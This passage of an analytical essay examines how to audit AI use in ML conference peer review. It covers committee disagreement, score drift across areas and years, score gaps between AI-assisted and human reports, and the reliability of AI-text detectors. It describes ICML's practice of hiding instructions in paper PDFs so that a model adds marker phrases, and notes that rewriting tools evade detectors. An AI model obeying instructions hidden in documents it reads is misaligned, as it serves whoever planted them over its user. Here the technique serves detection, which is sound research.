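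Noise in the measure of quality can cause false alarms. Suppose papers from top universities are one point better than others, and only half of the variation in double-blind scores within each group of papers reflects quality. In a simple linear model, adjusting for those scores removes only half of the real gap, and the remaining half point looks like favouritism. Stelmakh and colleagues found that the false alarm rate could reach 50% or more under plausible conditions. Larger samples made the problem worse because the estimate of the spurious gap became more precise. The double-blind reviewers in their simulation agreed more closely than the real ones, with a correlation of 0.6 compared with 0.38.

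The same error could affect an audit of AI use. If reviewers used AI more often on strong papers, and the auditor adjusted for quality with the human reviewers' average score, the auditor would mistake part of the papers' real strength for higher scoring by AI-assisted reviewers. Comparing reviews of the same paper written with and without AI avoids this error.

The statistical model has two further problems. It assumes a particular mathematical relationship between quality and acceptance, which may be wrong, and it treats several reports by one reviewer as independent evidence.

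Better statistics cannot fix problems that come from the experiment's design. Suppose some lenient reviewers prefer papers by famous authors. They can identify and bid for those papers only in the single-blind group, so famous authors get more lenient reviewers and higher scores there, even if seeing the names changes nobody's opinion of a paper. Hiding the names during bidding prevents this. However, Stelmakh and colleagues constructed a case in which the matching software still produced systematically different assignments for two randomly chosen groups. They chose the similarity scores to produce this result, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. They also make no claim about whether the biases reported at the conference were real.

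Their solution is to reorder the steps so that everyone bids without seeing names, the software assigns two reviewers to each selected paper, and a coin toss then decides which of the two sees the authors' names. One of their tests uses only the pairs who disagree. If names don't matter, each reviewer in a pair is equally likely to be the one who recommends acceptance. If names help famous authors, the reviewer who saw the names will be the one recommending acceptance more often for famous authors' papers than for other papers.

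The test uses only one decision from each reviewer, so 242 reviewers would provide evidence on 121 papers, not 500. Stelmakh and colleagues note that the design can also test other parts of the review process, such as the questionnaire. A conference could use the same coin toss to decide which of the two reviewers may use a language model.

### How often two committees disagree

An audit of decisions has to allow for how often reviewers disagree anyway. NeurIPS measured this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second.

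| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |

In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The rate of disagreement was lower in 2021 partly because authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reports, and the table includes these among the papers that neither committee accepted. Huang calculates that the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the other 764. Some authors also put more effort into answering the committee that seemed more favourable, which may have skewed the result.

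Not all of this disagreement is random. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and senior area chairs about the papers on which the committees had differed, and received feedback on 99 of the 203. In 48% of the responses, the chair described the paper as borderline. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Discussion did little to bring the committees closer, as the correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when authors first received the reports and 0.586 at the end.

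The experiments give auditors a baseline. If a conference repeated the 2021 experiment but allowed AI in only one committee, the committees might disagree on 200 papers for reasons unrelated to AI, so the auditor would have to compare how many of those papers each committee accepted. In 2021, the first committee alone accepted 107 papers and the second alone accepted 96, an unremarkable split for two committees under the same rules. With 203 disagreements, the imbalance would be statistically significant only if the committee using AI accepted at least 116 papers that the other rejected. That is a net gain of 29 papers, or 3.3% of the 882. In an experiment the size of the one in 2014, the gain would have to be about 9%.

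Scores would provide a more sensitive test. With three reports per committee and the 2014 variances, the average score difference across 882 papers would have a standard error of only about 0.03 points. Scores could also reveal an advantage that doesn't appear in decisions, because two committees with the same acceptance target may accept the same number of papers even if one scores more generously. But if both committees used AI equally often, their scores would rise together and the comparison would show no difference.

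### Does a 5 mean the same thing in every field?

Because distant research areas share few reviewers, their standards can differ without anyone noticing. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) looked for such differences in 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2026. It grouped the papers by research topic and compared acceptance rates across topics for papers with nearly the same average score.

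Among papers scoring around 5.0, the five topics with the highest acceptance rates averaged 52.6%, while the five with the lowest averaged 6.6%. This eightfold ratio is the largest in the study, and it compares the extremes among 55 topics. The typical difference is much smaller, with a median gap between two topics of 6.18 percentage points at around that score in 2026.

Chance alone can produce gaps of that size. If two topics each had 50 papers and the same true acceptance rate of 30%, their observed rates would differ by a median of about 6 points. Chance differences would be smaller for larger topics, but the median gap is still weak evidence that standards vary. A joint test provides better evidence. It found that topics help predict acceptance once the score and year are known, with a p-value of 0.028 in a strict version that counts each paper once. Topic therefore probably matters,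 though far less than the eightfold ratio suggests.

Even a large gap would not show which papers were better. Suppose papers that score 5 in one field are accepted twice as often as papers that score 5 in another. Reviewers in the first field may be harsher, so a 5 there goes to better papers and the area chairs are right to accept more of them. Or reviewers in both fields may use the same standard while the chairs favour a fashionable topic. The scores and decisions would look the same either way. The additive model has the same problem when groups of reviewers share no papers.

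The study checked some simple explanations for why acceptance rates differ between areas. Reviewers on stricter topics did not report more confidence, which they might have done if expertise made them stricter. Giving every area's scores the same average and spread left 79% of the differences in acceptance rates in place. Acceptance rates also did not fall more steeply in areas that grew faster. These checks rule out only the simplest versions of each explanation, because confidence is an imperfect measure of expertise and a growing area can attract strong papers as well as weak ones.

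Outsiders could not repeat the study at NeurIPS because authors there choose whether to publish the reports on their rejected papers. The public sample for 2024 contained about 4,562 accepted papers and only 268 rejected ones. The conference could run the audit on its complete records.

### Have standards changed over time?

The ICLR study also estimated the average score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance. Between 2024 and 2026, this threshold fell by 0.33 to 1.09 points across the 14 research areas with data for all three years, while submissions rose from 7,237 to 18,790. ICLR's overall acceptance rate fell from 32.2% in 2025 to 28.5% in 2026, so the lower threshold does not mean the conference became easier to get into. Median scores also fell between 2025 and 2026, from an average of 5.46 to 4.29 in ten fast-growing topics and from 4.97 to 4.22 in ten established topics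 that were shrinking or growing slowly.

When a conference accepts a roughly fixed share of papers and all scores fall, the acceptance threshold falls too. It may have fallen because reviewers became harsher, which would be drift, because the papers became weaker, or because area chairs changed how they use the scores. If AI-assisted reports had raised scores and nothing else had changed, the threshold should have risen. Its fall doesn't rule out a score advantage for papers with AI-assisted reports, because harsher human scoring or weaker papers could have outweighed it.

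Changes in a conference's procedures can also look like changes in standards. ICLR reviewers could give only 1, 3, 6 or 8 in 2020, used a ten-point scale in 2021, and could choose from six values from 2022 to 2025. Authors have also become more likely to withdraw papers with low scores. Huang estimated how often two committees of two reviewers would disagree at ICLR. Among papers that received a decision, disagreement appeared to rise by 0.62 percentage points a year from 2017 to 2025. With withdrawn papers included, the rise was only 0.21 points a year, too small to distinguish from zero. About two-thirds of the apparent decline in reliability came from withdrawals changing which papers received a decision.

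To measure drift directly, a conference would have to give some of the same papers to reviewers in different years. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* suggests shared anchor papers as one way to link the standards of different areas, and such papers could also link different years. Suppose a conference collected 300 extra reports, three on each of 100 papers from two years earlier. If its scores varied as much as those at NeurIPS in 2014, the standard error of the average change would be about 0.1 points. The conference could then usually detect a shift as large as the smallest fall in the ICLR thresholds.

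Having human reviewers rescore old papers is a difficult way to test for a shift in standards, because they may recognise a paper or know whether a conference accepted it. They may also have good reason to score it lower, since an idea that was new two years ago may now be familiar. The organisers could ask for separate scores on correctness and novelty, and treat a fall in correctness scores as the clearer sign of a harsher standard.

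## Do AI-assisted reports give the same papers higher scores?

With a term for AI assistance, the additive model becomes:

score = paper quality + reviewer offset + AI term + individual opinion

The AI term represents the score advantage of AI-assisted reports. It is zero for human-written reports and the same for every AI-assisted report. Subtracting a human-written report's score from an AI-assisted report's score on the same paper cancels the paper's quality. This leaves the AI term plus any difference in the two reviewers' leniency and in their opinions of the paper.

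A single pair of scores gives almost no information about the AI term. Arbuzov and colleagues found that first-round scores of the same paper at ICLR 2025 had a variance of 2.05, so the gap between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 2 points. Averaging the gap over 3,000 papers, with one pair from each, reduces the standard error to about 0.04 points, which is small enough to detect an average gap of 0.1 points.

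Averaging removes random differences in leniency but not systematic ones. Suppose half of all reviewers score half a point too high, the other half score half a point too low, and AI use has no effect on anyone's scores. If 20% of the lenient reviewers and 12% of the harsh ones use AI, AI-assisted reports will score the same papers 0.15 points higher on average than human-written reports. A larger sample would only measure this misleading gap more precisely.

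Time pressure could also mislead an auditor into thinking that AI assistance raises or lowers scores. Reviewers at ICLR 2026 had two weeks to review five papers each, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). A rushed reviewer may use a model and also miss flaws that would have lowered the score. Another may dismiss the paper after a quick read and ask a model to write up the rejection.

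### The gap at ICLR 2024

ICLR publishes the reports on both rejected and accepted papers, so outsiders can compare their scores. For *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, on all 28,028 reports from ICLR 2024. They estimate that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of the reports with AI assistance, after allowing for the 1.7% of reports that the detector wrongly flags. The main figures stayed the same when they added open-source detectors for the version published in 2025.

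Russo Latona and colleagues compared scores for 3,357 papers that each had at least one AI-assisted report and at least two human-written ones. They set aside one human score as a separate indication of the paper's quality, then compared the AI-assisted score with another human score. They repeated this for every combination of scores and gave each paper equal weight. AI-assisted scores were 0.14 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.19. When the score set aside was a 1, the lowest possible, the gap was 0.45 points.

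The scores ICLR allowed that year (1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10) were unevenly spaced, so the team also fitted a model that uses only their order. When an AI-assisted and a human-written report gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher an estimated 53.4% of the time.

A small average effect can result from a larger effect in only some reports. Many reviewers use a model only to polish a finished report, and Russo Latona and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from having a model write the entire report. If AI use affected scores in only a quarter of the AI-assisted reports, it would have to raise those scores by an average of 0.56 points to produce the overall average of 0.14.

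### Did the higher scores get papers accepted?

To find out whether AI-assisted reports affected decisions, the same team paired papers that had the same number of reports and identical scores except for one. One paper in each pair had exactly one AI-assisted report, and the other had none. For example, a paper with human scores of 6 and 5 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could match a paper with human scores of 6, 5 and 7. Among the possible matches, the team chose the paper whose abstract and reports were most similar in content.

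Across about 2,580 pairs, papers with an AI-assisted report were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged at least 5 but less than 6, the difference was 4.9 points, and those without an AI-assisted report were accepted 73.6% of the time.

The papers were matched strictly on scores but loosely on everything else. Only 19.6% of the pairs had a keyword in common, compared with 1% of random pairs, so most matched papers were on noticeably different topics. Two or three shared scores are also a noisy measure of quality. If reviewers use AI more often in fields with stronger papers, the papers with AI-assisted reports could be better than their matches despite having the same human scores.

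Matching on scores can also hide part of an effect. If another reviewer raises a 5 to a 6 because of an enthusiastic AI-assisted report, the method will match the paper with one that also received a 6, and the comparison will leave out the benefit of that change.

The borderline result is fragile. The team calculated that an unmeasured difference between matched papers could make it non-significant by giving one paper in each pair a 52% chance, instead of 50%, of being the one with the AI-assisted report. The team also tested seven score ranges, and only the borderline range gave a significant result (p = 0.024). If AI use had no effect, seven independent tests would produce at least one result that strong about 16% of the time. However, borderline papers are where one would expect an effect, so the result is more credible than if it had appeared in an arbitrary range.

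By a rough calculation, the score gap may not explain all of the difference in acceptance. Adding 0.14 points to one of four scores raises a paper's average by 0.035 points. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) estimated how acceptance at ICLR 2024 and 2025 depended on average scores. Their estimate implies that an extra 0.035 points would add at most 3 percentage points to a paper's chance of acceptance, and about 2.3 points for a paper that already had a 73.6% chance. The matched study found larger effects, but its 95% interval for borderline papers runs from about 0.5 to 9 points. The excess could come from chance, from a difference between the matched papers, or from the text of AI-assisted reports, if area chairs find it more persuasive.

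### Weak papers gain the most

Sharma, Joachims and Dean compared reports on 10,945 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025 that had at least one AI-assisted report and one human-written report. They counted a report as AI-assisted if they estimated from its vocabulary that a model had written more than 15% of it. On human-written papers, AI-assisted reports scored 0.24 points higher than human-written reports on the same paper. On papers they classed as AI-assisted, the gap was 0.34 points.

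These gaps are about twice as large as the one Russo Latona and colleagues found. The extra year of data doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Sharma and colleagues estimate a gap of 0.27 points for ICLR 2024 alone when comparing human-written papers in the same research area. The two teams flagged similar shares of that year's reports, 15.5% and 17.4% before correction, but their detectors may have flagged different reports.

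The gap also depends on how good the paper is. Sharma and colleagues set aside one human score for each paper and used it to sort the papers into four groups. If they had sorted by the same human scores they compared with the AI-assisted ones, papers with an unusually low human score would have gone into the weakest group, making the AI-assisted scores there look high. Among papers whose set-aside score was 3 or lower, AI-assisted reports gave scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on average than human-written ones. For medium and strong papers, the gap was almost zero.

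AI-assisted reports give higher scores on average and also narrow the gap between weak and strong papers, so the AI term would have to shrink as paper quality rises. Subtracting a constant 0.24 points from every AI-assisted score would leave weak papers about 0.2 points too high and strong papers about 0.24 points too low.

The pattern also makes the effect on decisions less certain. An extra half point rarely gets a paper accepted when every other reviewer wants to reject it. Sharma and colleagues found little gap on medium-quality papers, where a small increase matters most, but the matched study found its clearest effect on acceptance among those papers. Neither result rules out the other, because the studies used different detectors and grouped papers differently.

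Public data from NeurIPS and ICML can't settle this question, because they include few rejected papers. On human-written papers, the estimated score gap was 0.02 points at NeurIPS 2024 and −0.01 at NeurIPS 2025, neither distinguishable from zero. It was 0.08 points at ICML 2025, on a five-point scale. When Sharma and colleagues looked only at accepted ICLR papers, the gap fell to −0.05. AI use could therefore still have raised scores at NeurIPS, among the rejected papers missing from the data.

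### Do AI-assisted reports favour AI-assisted papers?

In the ICLR data, AI-assisted reports gave higher average scores than human-written ones, especially to AI-assisted papers. Human-written papers averaged 5.12 in human-written reports and 5.37 in AI-assisted ones, a gap of 0.25 points. AI-assisted papers averaged 4.15 and 4.78, a gap of 0.63 points. The larger gap seems at first to show favouritism towards AI-assisted papers. Sharma and colleagues then made a stricter comparison.

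| What they compared | Gap on human-written papers | Gap on AI-assisted papers | Apparent favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Reports on papers in the same research area | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Reports on the same paper | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

Adjusting for research area made no difference, but comparing reports on the same paper removed about three-quarters of the apparent favouritism. This suggests that the AI-assisted papers that received AI-assisted reports were better than those that didn't. The remaining 0.10 points were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.058).

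Even this remainder could arise without favouritism, because AI-assisted papers were more often weak. In the sample that Sharma and colleagues sorted by quality, 52% of AI-assisted papers were in the weakest group, compared with 28% of human-written papers. If AI-assisted reports added 0.45 points to every paper in that group, whether AI-assisted or human-written, and nothing to any other paper, AI-assisted papers would gain 0.23 points on average and human-written papers 0.12. Both gains are smaller than the measured ones, but the difference between them, 0.11, is close to the measured difference of 0.10.

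Sharma and colleagues compared reports on the same paper within each of four quality groups and found no significant favouritism in any of them. The tests were weak because each group contained only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers. The estimate for the strongest group was 0.37 points, based on just 29 papers. The data therefore rule out favouritism as large as the raw averages suggested, but not a smaller amount.

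### Area chairs' summaries

By the same 15% threshold, up to 49% of area chairs' written recommendations at ICLR 2025 were AI-assisted. Sharma and colleagues compared papers in the same research area with the same average score and level of reviewer disagreement, and found that the odds of acceptance were 24% higher when the chair's recommendation was AI-assisted. For a paper with an even chance of acceptance, that would mean a probability of 55%. The effect would be the same if one of four reviewers raised their score by about a quarter of a point.

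The published 95% interval for this result is too narrow. The analysis estimates an effect of 0.214 on the log-odds scale, with an interval from 0.204 to 0.224, which is a margin of error of 0.01. With about 19,000 papers, the margin would be at least 0.06 even if half the recommendations were AI-assisted and every paper had an even chance of acceptance. A more realistic margin of about 0.1 would still leave the effect above zero.

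It's harder to say what causes the effect. A chair may decide to accept a paper first and then ask a model to summarise the favourable reports. Sharma and colleagues suggest that chairs may prefer to write rejections themselves, because these need more detailed criticism, or that lenient chairs may use AI more. The chairs were probably not just copying a model's recommendation. When the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write recommendations for 230 ICLR 2025 papers from the reviewers' reports, it recommended accepting 19.1%, while the conference accepted 46.5%.

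### Scores at ICLR 2026

The detection company Pangram analysed all 75,800 reports on 19,490 papers at ICLR 2026. Its detector labelled the text of 15,899 reports as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reports (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). The label applies only to the text, so a reviewer could still have chosen the score and asked a model to write everything else. The labels are also uncertain. On a sample of about 600 of the papers, Pangram's detector classed 24% of reports as fully AI-generated, while another detector, *Sem-Detect* (2026), classed 5% that way.

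Average scores rose with the amount of AI involvement. Plagiarism Today puts them at about 4.1 for fully human-written reports and 4.4 for those labelled fully AI-generated, based on Pangram's chart. Emi argues that reviewers must be handing over their judgement to the models, because the averages would be the same if AI only reworded their opinions. But the two groups of reviewers could have had different papers or different standards, so the difference in averages doesn't establish Emi's conclusion.

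Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, removed the first of these problems. Using Pangram's labels, they selected about 9,000 papers that each had one report labelled fully human-written and one labelled fully AI-generated. The human-written reports gave an average score of 4.13 and the AI-generated reports 4.43, a gap of 0.30 points or about 7%. Their abstract wrongly describes the gap as a full point, and the main text gives it as 10%. If scores varied as much as they did in 2025, the standard error of the gap would be only about 0.02 points. Pangram found about the same gap when it compared all reports, so differences between papers probably explain little of it.

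Differences between reviewers remain a possible explanation. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output, contrary to Abdulhai and colleagues' statement that it prohibited reviewers from using AI to generate reports. But Emi notes that having a model write an entire report could violate the conference's code of ethics. Reviewers who did so anyway may be less careful than their colleagues even when they don't use AI.

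The 2026 gap is larger than in earlier years, but this doesn't show that the effect of AI use is growing. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the two extremes and left out reports that reviewers had only edited with AI, while the earlier studies grouped all reports with enough AI text together. ICLR's rating scale also changed after 2025.

The timing of the scores may also matter. The 2026 scores appear to predate the authors' replies, whereas Sharma and colleagues used final scores. Arbuzov and colleagues found that, among ICLR 2025 papers that reached a decision, reviewers raised 30% of scores after the first round and lowered only 1.5%. Reviewers raised half of the scores that were more than 2.5 points below those of the paper's other reviewers. If human-written reports more often contain the lowest score, these revisions would shrink the initial advantage of AI-assisted reports, and final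 scores would understate it.

Higher scores are less of a problem if they still identify the better papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) compared how well human reports and reports labelled AI-generated predicted ICLR 2026 decisions on 8,015 papers that had both. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average score from human reports was higher for the accepted paper 82% of the time, compared with 71% for reports labelled AI-generated.

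Part of this difference arises because most papers had more human reports, and averaging more scores reduces noise. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two reports of each kind, the figures were 80% and 75%. All the reports together gave 88%, so the AI-labelled reports seem to add information. However, the decisions drew on these same scores.

### Would these reviewers have given higher scores anyway?

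Some evidence suggests that AI-assisted reports come from a different mix of reviewers. On human-written papers at ICLR 2024 and 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that AI-assisted reports stated slightly lower confidence than other reports on the same paper, by 0.12 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Reviewers who know less about a topic may be more likely to ask a model for help. Reviewers may also state lower confidence because they relied on a model.

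Cortes and Lawrence also found higher scores and slightly lower confidence in late reports at NeurIPS 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. If reviewers who are running late now use AI more often than others, lateness could explain some of today's gap. An auditor with access to submission times could check this by comparing AI-assisted and human-written reports submitted equally close to the deadline.

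Conferences can run a stronger test because they know who wrote each report. They could take reviewers who used AI for some papers but not others and measure each score against the other reviewers' scores for the same paper. Comparing each reviewer's AI-assisted reports with their human-written ones would cancel out any constant leniency. With 2,000 reviewers who each wrote two reports of each kind on papers with three other reports, the standard error would be about 0.04 points, small enough to detect a gap of 0.14.

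This would still not fully isolate the effect of AI, because reviewers choose which papers to use it on. A reviewer might write a detailed report unaided on a paper with an obvious flaw, and ask a model for help with one that seems fine but is hard to follow. That reviewer would score the second paper higher even without AI. Random assignment of AI use, which Kim and colleagues studied at ICML 2026, avoids this problem.

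## How reliably can an audit tell which reports were AI-assisted?

A conference knows who wrote each report, so it can check individual reviewers for leniency, but it rarely has a record of whether they used a language model. An audit of AI assistance therefore has to rely on labels that may be wrong, and all the score gaps in the previous section depend on such labels. The labels can come from trained detectors, word frequencies, markers hidden in the submitted papers, or statements from the reviewers themselves.

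### Trained detectors

Companies such as GPTZero and Pangram train their detectors on large collections of human and AI text, and both detectors label a report "AI", "Mixed" or "Human". Measuring their errors requires reports of known origin. Saha, Juneja and colleagues assembled 50,156 of them for *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). They began with 3,499 reports that reviewers wrote for conferences between 2013 and 2017, years before ChatGPT. They then had language models write new reports on the same papers, expand a reviewer's key points into a full report, or polish a reviewer's grammar and flow without changing the content.

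The table shows how often three of the five detectors tested in the study gave the label "AI". The rows involving a model use the harder test set, which has newer models and more varied prompts.

| How the report was written | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT (open source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a reviewer alone | 0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| By a reviewer, then polished by a model | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
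| By a model, from a reviewer's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| By a model, from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |

Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences can't enforce a rule that lets reviewers use AI only for polishing. NeurIPS received over 75,000 reports in 2025, so a 3% error rate would mean 2,250 false accusations. The commercial detectors may also do worse in practice than in this test, because their training data could have included the old human reports.

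An audit of scores can tolerate a detector that labels AI-polished reports as AI-generated, since those reports are AI-assisted anyway. Labelling them as human is a more serious error. Pangram labelled 74.7% of polished reports "Human", while GPTZero labelled 10.5% "Human" and most of the rest "Mixed".

The two detectors would therefore produce very different results for the same conference. Suppose reviewers wrote 500 of 1,000 reports alone, polished 400 with a model, and had a model write the other 100. At the error rates above, Pangram would label about 200 reports "AI" or "Mixed", and GPTZero about 460, and both would be mostly right about the text. If polishing leaves scores unchanged but the model-written reports score half a point too high, the reports Pangram flagged would average about 0.25 points above the rest, and those GPTZero flagged only about 0.11 points.

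The label "AI" is also weak evidence of who judged the paper. When a model expanded a reviewer's key points, Pangram labeled 92.6% of the resulting reports "AI" and 5.8% "Mixed", although the reviewer had supplied the assessment. Some reviewers may also submit a model's points by accident. Saha and colleagues found that a model asked to polish a report sometimes adds new points, especially if the reviewer attaches the paper or doesn't tell the model to preserve the content. They argue that the 21% of ICLR 2026 reports that Pangram estimated to be fully AI-generated probably include many with substantial human input.

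A second detector produced a similar estimate. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a model on older reports. Of the 2025 reports, it classed about 20% at ICLR and 12% at the journal *Nature Communications* as AI-generated. The agreement only weakly supports Pangram's figure, because both detectors could be making the same mistake about mixed reports.

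Reviewers can also disguise AI text. After Saha and colleagues ran AI-generated reports through a commercial rewriting tool, Pangram labelled 44.6% of them "AI" and 48.2% "Mixed", while the three open-source detectors labelled them all human. No text detector can identify a reviewer who asks a model whether to accept a paper and then writes the report unaided.

### Word frequencies

Language models overuse certain words. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) found that a sentence in an ICLR report was 9.8 times as likely to contain "commendable" in 2024 as before, and 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous". Liang and colleagues used such shifts to estimate how much of a conference's review text came from language models, without classifying any single report.

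A simplified version with one word shows how this works. Suppose an adjective appears in 1 of every 1,000 sentences by human reviewers and in 41 of every 1,000 by a model. If it appears in 5 of every 1,000 sentences at this year's conference, the share of AI text is:

(5 − 1) / (41 − 1) = 10%

The full method uses all non-technical adjectives together. It estimates how often humans use each adjective from old reports, and how often AI does from reports that a model writes under the same reviewing instructions. It then finds the mixture of the two that makes the new reports most probable. Liang and colleagues estimated that models had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences in 2023 and 2024, including 10.6% of sentences at ICLR 2024. GPTZero's estimate of 15.8% for ICLR 2024 doesn't contradict this, because it is a share of reports rather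 than sentences.

The method is designed not to detect spell-checking and light edits. Its main drawback for a score audit is that it estimates a share for the whole conference, which doesn't show which reports to compare. Sharma and colleagues addressed this by applying the method to each report separately. Their 15% threshold flagged 26.7% of reports at ICLR 2025.

Estimates for individual reports are much noisier because each report contains few words. With the single adjective above, a report of 20 sentences would be estimated as entirely AI-written if the word appeared once and entirely human-written if it didn't. Using many words makes the estimates less extreme, but they are still noisy. The reference text also becomes outdated. Sharma and colleagues took theirs from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and acknowledge that they may have missed text from other models. When ICML 2026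 reviewers named the tools they had used, Claude and Gemini accounted for 38% of the mentions.

The conference-wide estimates still help show which kinds of reviewers use AI more. Liang and colleagues found more AI text in reports that were submitted within three days of the deadline, stated low confidence, or came from reviewers who didn't respond to the authors' replies. This supports the suspicion that lateness explains some of the score gap.

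### Hidden markers and disclosure

In 2026, ICML's organisers hid instructions in the papers' PDFs for a language model to include certain phrases in any report it wrote. They chose the phrases at random for each paper. They then searched the reports for these phrases, and a person checked every match.

In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues put the probability that this method wrongly flags even one report under the no-AI policy at 1 in 10,000. But they acknowledge that the markers may catch only the most careless use, where a reviewer gives the PDF to a model and copies out the answer. The markers miss reviewers who have a model polish their own draft without showing it the paper, who rewrite the model's output, or who ask it only for an explanation. Models also sometimes ignore the instructions to include the markers, although most followed them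 over 80% of the time in tests before the submission deadline. Reviewers could also avoid the markers, which were public knowledge for almost the entire review period.

Only reviewers can report uses that leave no trace in the text, such as asking a model to explain a proof. A conference that requires disclosure with each report, as ICLR did in 2026, can label the reports and compare the labels with scores. But reviewers who broke the rules have a strong reason to stay silent. ICML, for example, rejected 497 papers because of violations by 398 reviewers. An anonymous survey reduces the fear of punishment, but the organisers can't link its answers to particular reports, so it can only measure how common AI use is.

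### Three measurements at ICML 2026

Kim and colleagues report three measures of AI use under ICML's two policies.

| Measure | AI banned | Limited use allowed | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden markers | 1.5% of reports | 2.9% of reports | Text copied from a model that had read the PDF |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers | 91.5% of reviewers | Any use that reviewers remember and admit |
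| Pangram | 47.8% of reports | 63.0% of reports | Text labelled "AI" or "Mixed" |

The Pangram figures come from a sample of 800 reports, grouped by the AI policy for each paper. Pangram labelled as human-written 52.2% of reports on papers under the ban and 37.0% of reports on papers that allowed limited use. Some reviewers of the papers that allowed limited use were under the ban themselves.

Part of the gap between the marker and survey results comes from comparing a share of reports with a share of reviewers. The markers caught 795 reports by 506 reviewers, or roughly 5% of the reviewers under the ban, which is the figure to compare with the survey's 22.5%. The rest of the gap is unsurprising because the survey covers every kind of AI use, including polishing and background reading.

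The gap between the survey's estimate and Pangram's is harder to explain. The survey counts a reviewer who used AI on only one paper out of five as an AI user, so the share of AI-assisted reports should be lower than the survey's 22.5%. Pangram also misses most polishing, yet it flagged more than twice that figure. If the survey were accurate, Pangram would have to have wrongly flagged about a third of the unaided reports, but Saha and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged none of their reports from 2013–2017.

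Underreporting is a more likely explanation. Of the 732 reviewers who said they were under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using AI, but those most reluctant to admit it may not have answered the survey. Kim and colleagues also excluded the reviewers whom the markers had caught, though including them would raise the figure by only about four percentage points. Conscientious reviewers were overrepresented, since winners of the conference's top reviewing award made up 41% of respondents but 25% of all reviewers. Correcting for this raised the figure only to 23.3%.

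Pangram may also have flagged text from some reviewers who honestly answered "no", because the ban in ICML's *LLM Policy* did not cover inadvertent use of language models in tools such as spelling and grammar checkers.

The measures also give different estimates of how much the ban changed reviewers' behaviour, which matters for interpreting ICML's randomised experiment. Reported use was 69 percentage points lower under the ban, but that comparison includes reviewers who had asked for a particular policy. Among reviewers whom ICML assigned at random, Pangram labelled 48.2% of reports human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy, a difference of 13 points. The true difference could be larger, because Pangram misses most polishing and all background help.

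### What mislabelling does to the score advantage

Suppose 90% of the reports labelled AI-assisted really are, but so are 30% of those labelled human-written. Each group's average score then includes part of the AI advantage, and the comparison shows only the difference:

measured gap = true advantage × (0.90 − 0.30)

The 0.14-point gap at ICLR 2024 would then imply a true advantage of 0.14/0.60 = 0.23 points. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) traces this shrinkage to a 1973 result by Aigner and stresses that a larger sample doesn't remove it. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) derives a similar bias for audits that have to infer people's race.

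The 90% is realistic for ICLR 2024, where GPTZero flagged 4,887 reports and Russo Latona and colleagues estimate that about 4,430 of them (91%) were AI-assisted. The 30% is my assumption, because they did not estimate how many AI-assisted reports the detector missed. If the 30% were instead 10%, the true advantage would be 0.18 points, and if it were 50%, the advantage would be 0.35 points.

Even an accurate detector can mislead when AI use is rare. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026) cites evidence that error rates below 1% can substantially bias an estimate. For example, if 10 of 1,000 reports are AI-generated and a detector catches them all but also flags 1% of the others, about half of the flagged reports will be human-written, and the measured gap in average score between AI-generated and human-written reports will be about half the true gap.

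Changing the detector's threshold does not rule out this problem. Russo Latona and colleagues got similar results when they flagged only reports to which GPTZero gave less than a 5% chance of being human-written, which cut the flagged share from 17% to roughly 7%. A stricter threshold raises the proportion of AI-assisted reports in the flagged group but moves more AI-assisted reports into the unflagged group. In the example above, the multiplier would rise only from 0.60 to about 0.64, even if every report flagged under the stricter rule were AI-assisted. An auditor could instead compare only the reports that the detector classifies confidently.

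### When labelling errors depend on the score

Dividing by 0.60 is valid only if the labelling errors are unrelated to the scores. This requires two conditions, neither of which can be assumed in peer review: the AI-assisted reports that the detector misses must have the same average advantage as those it catches, and the human-written reports it flags must score like other human-written reports on the same papers.

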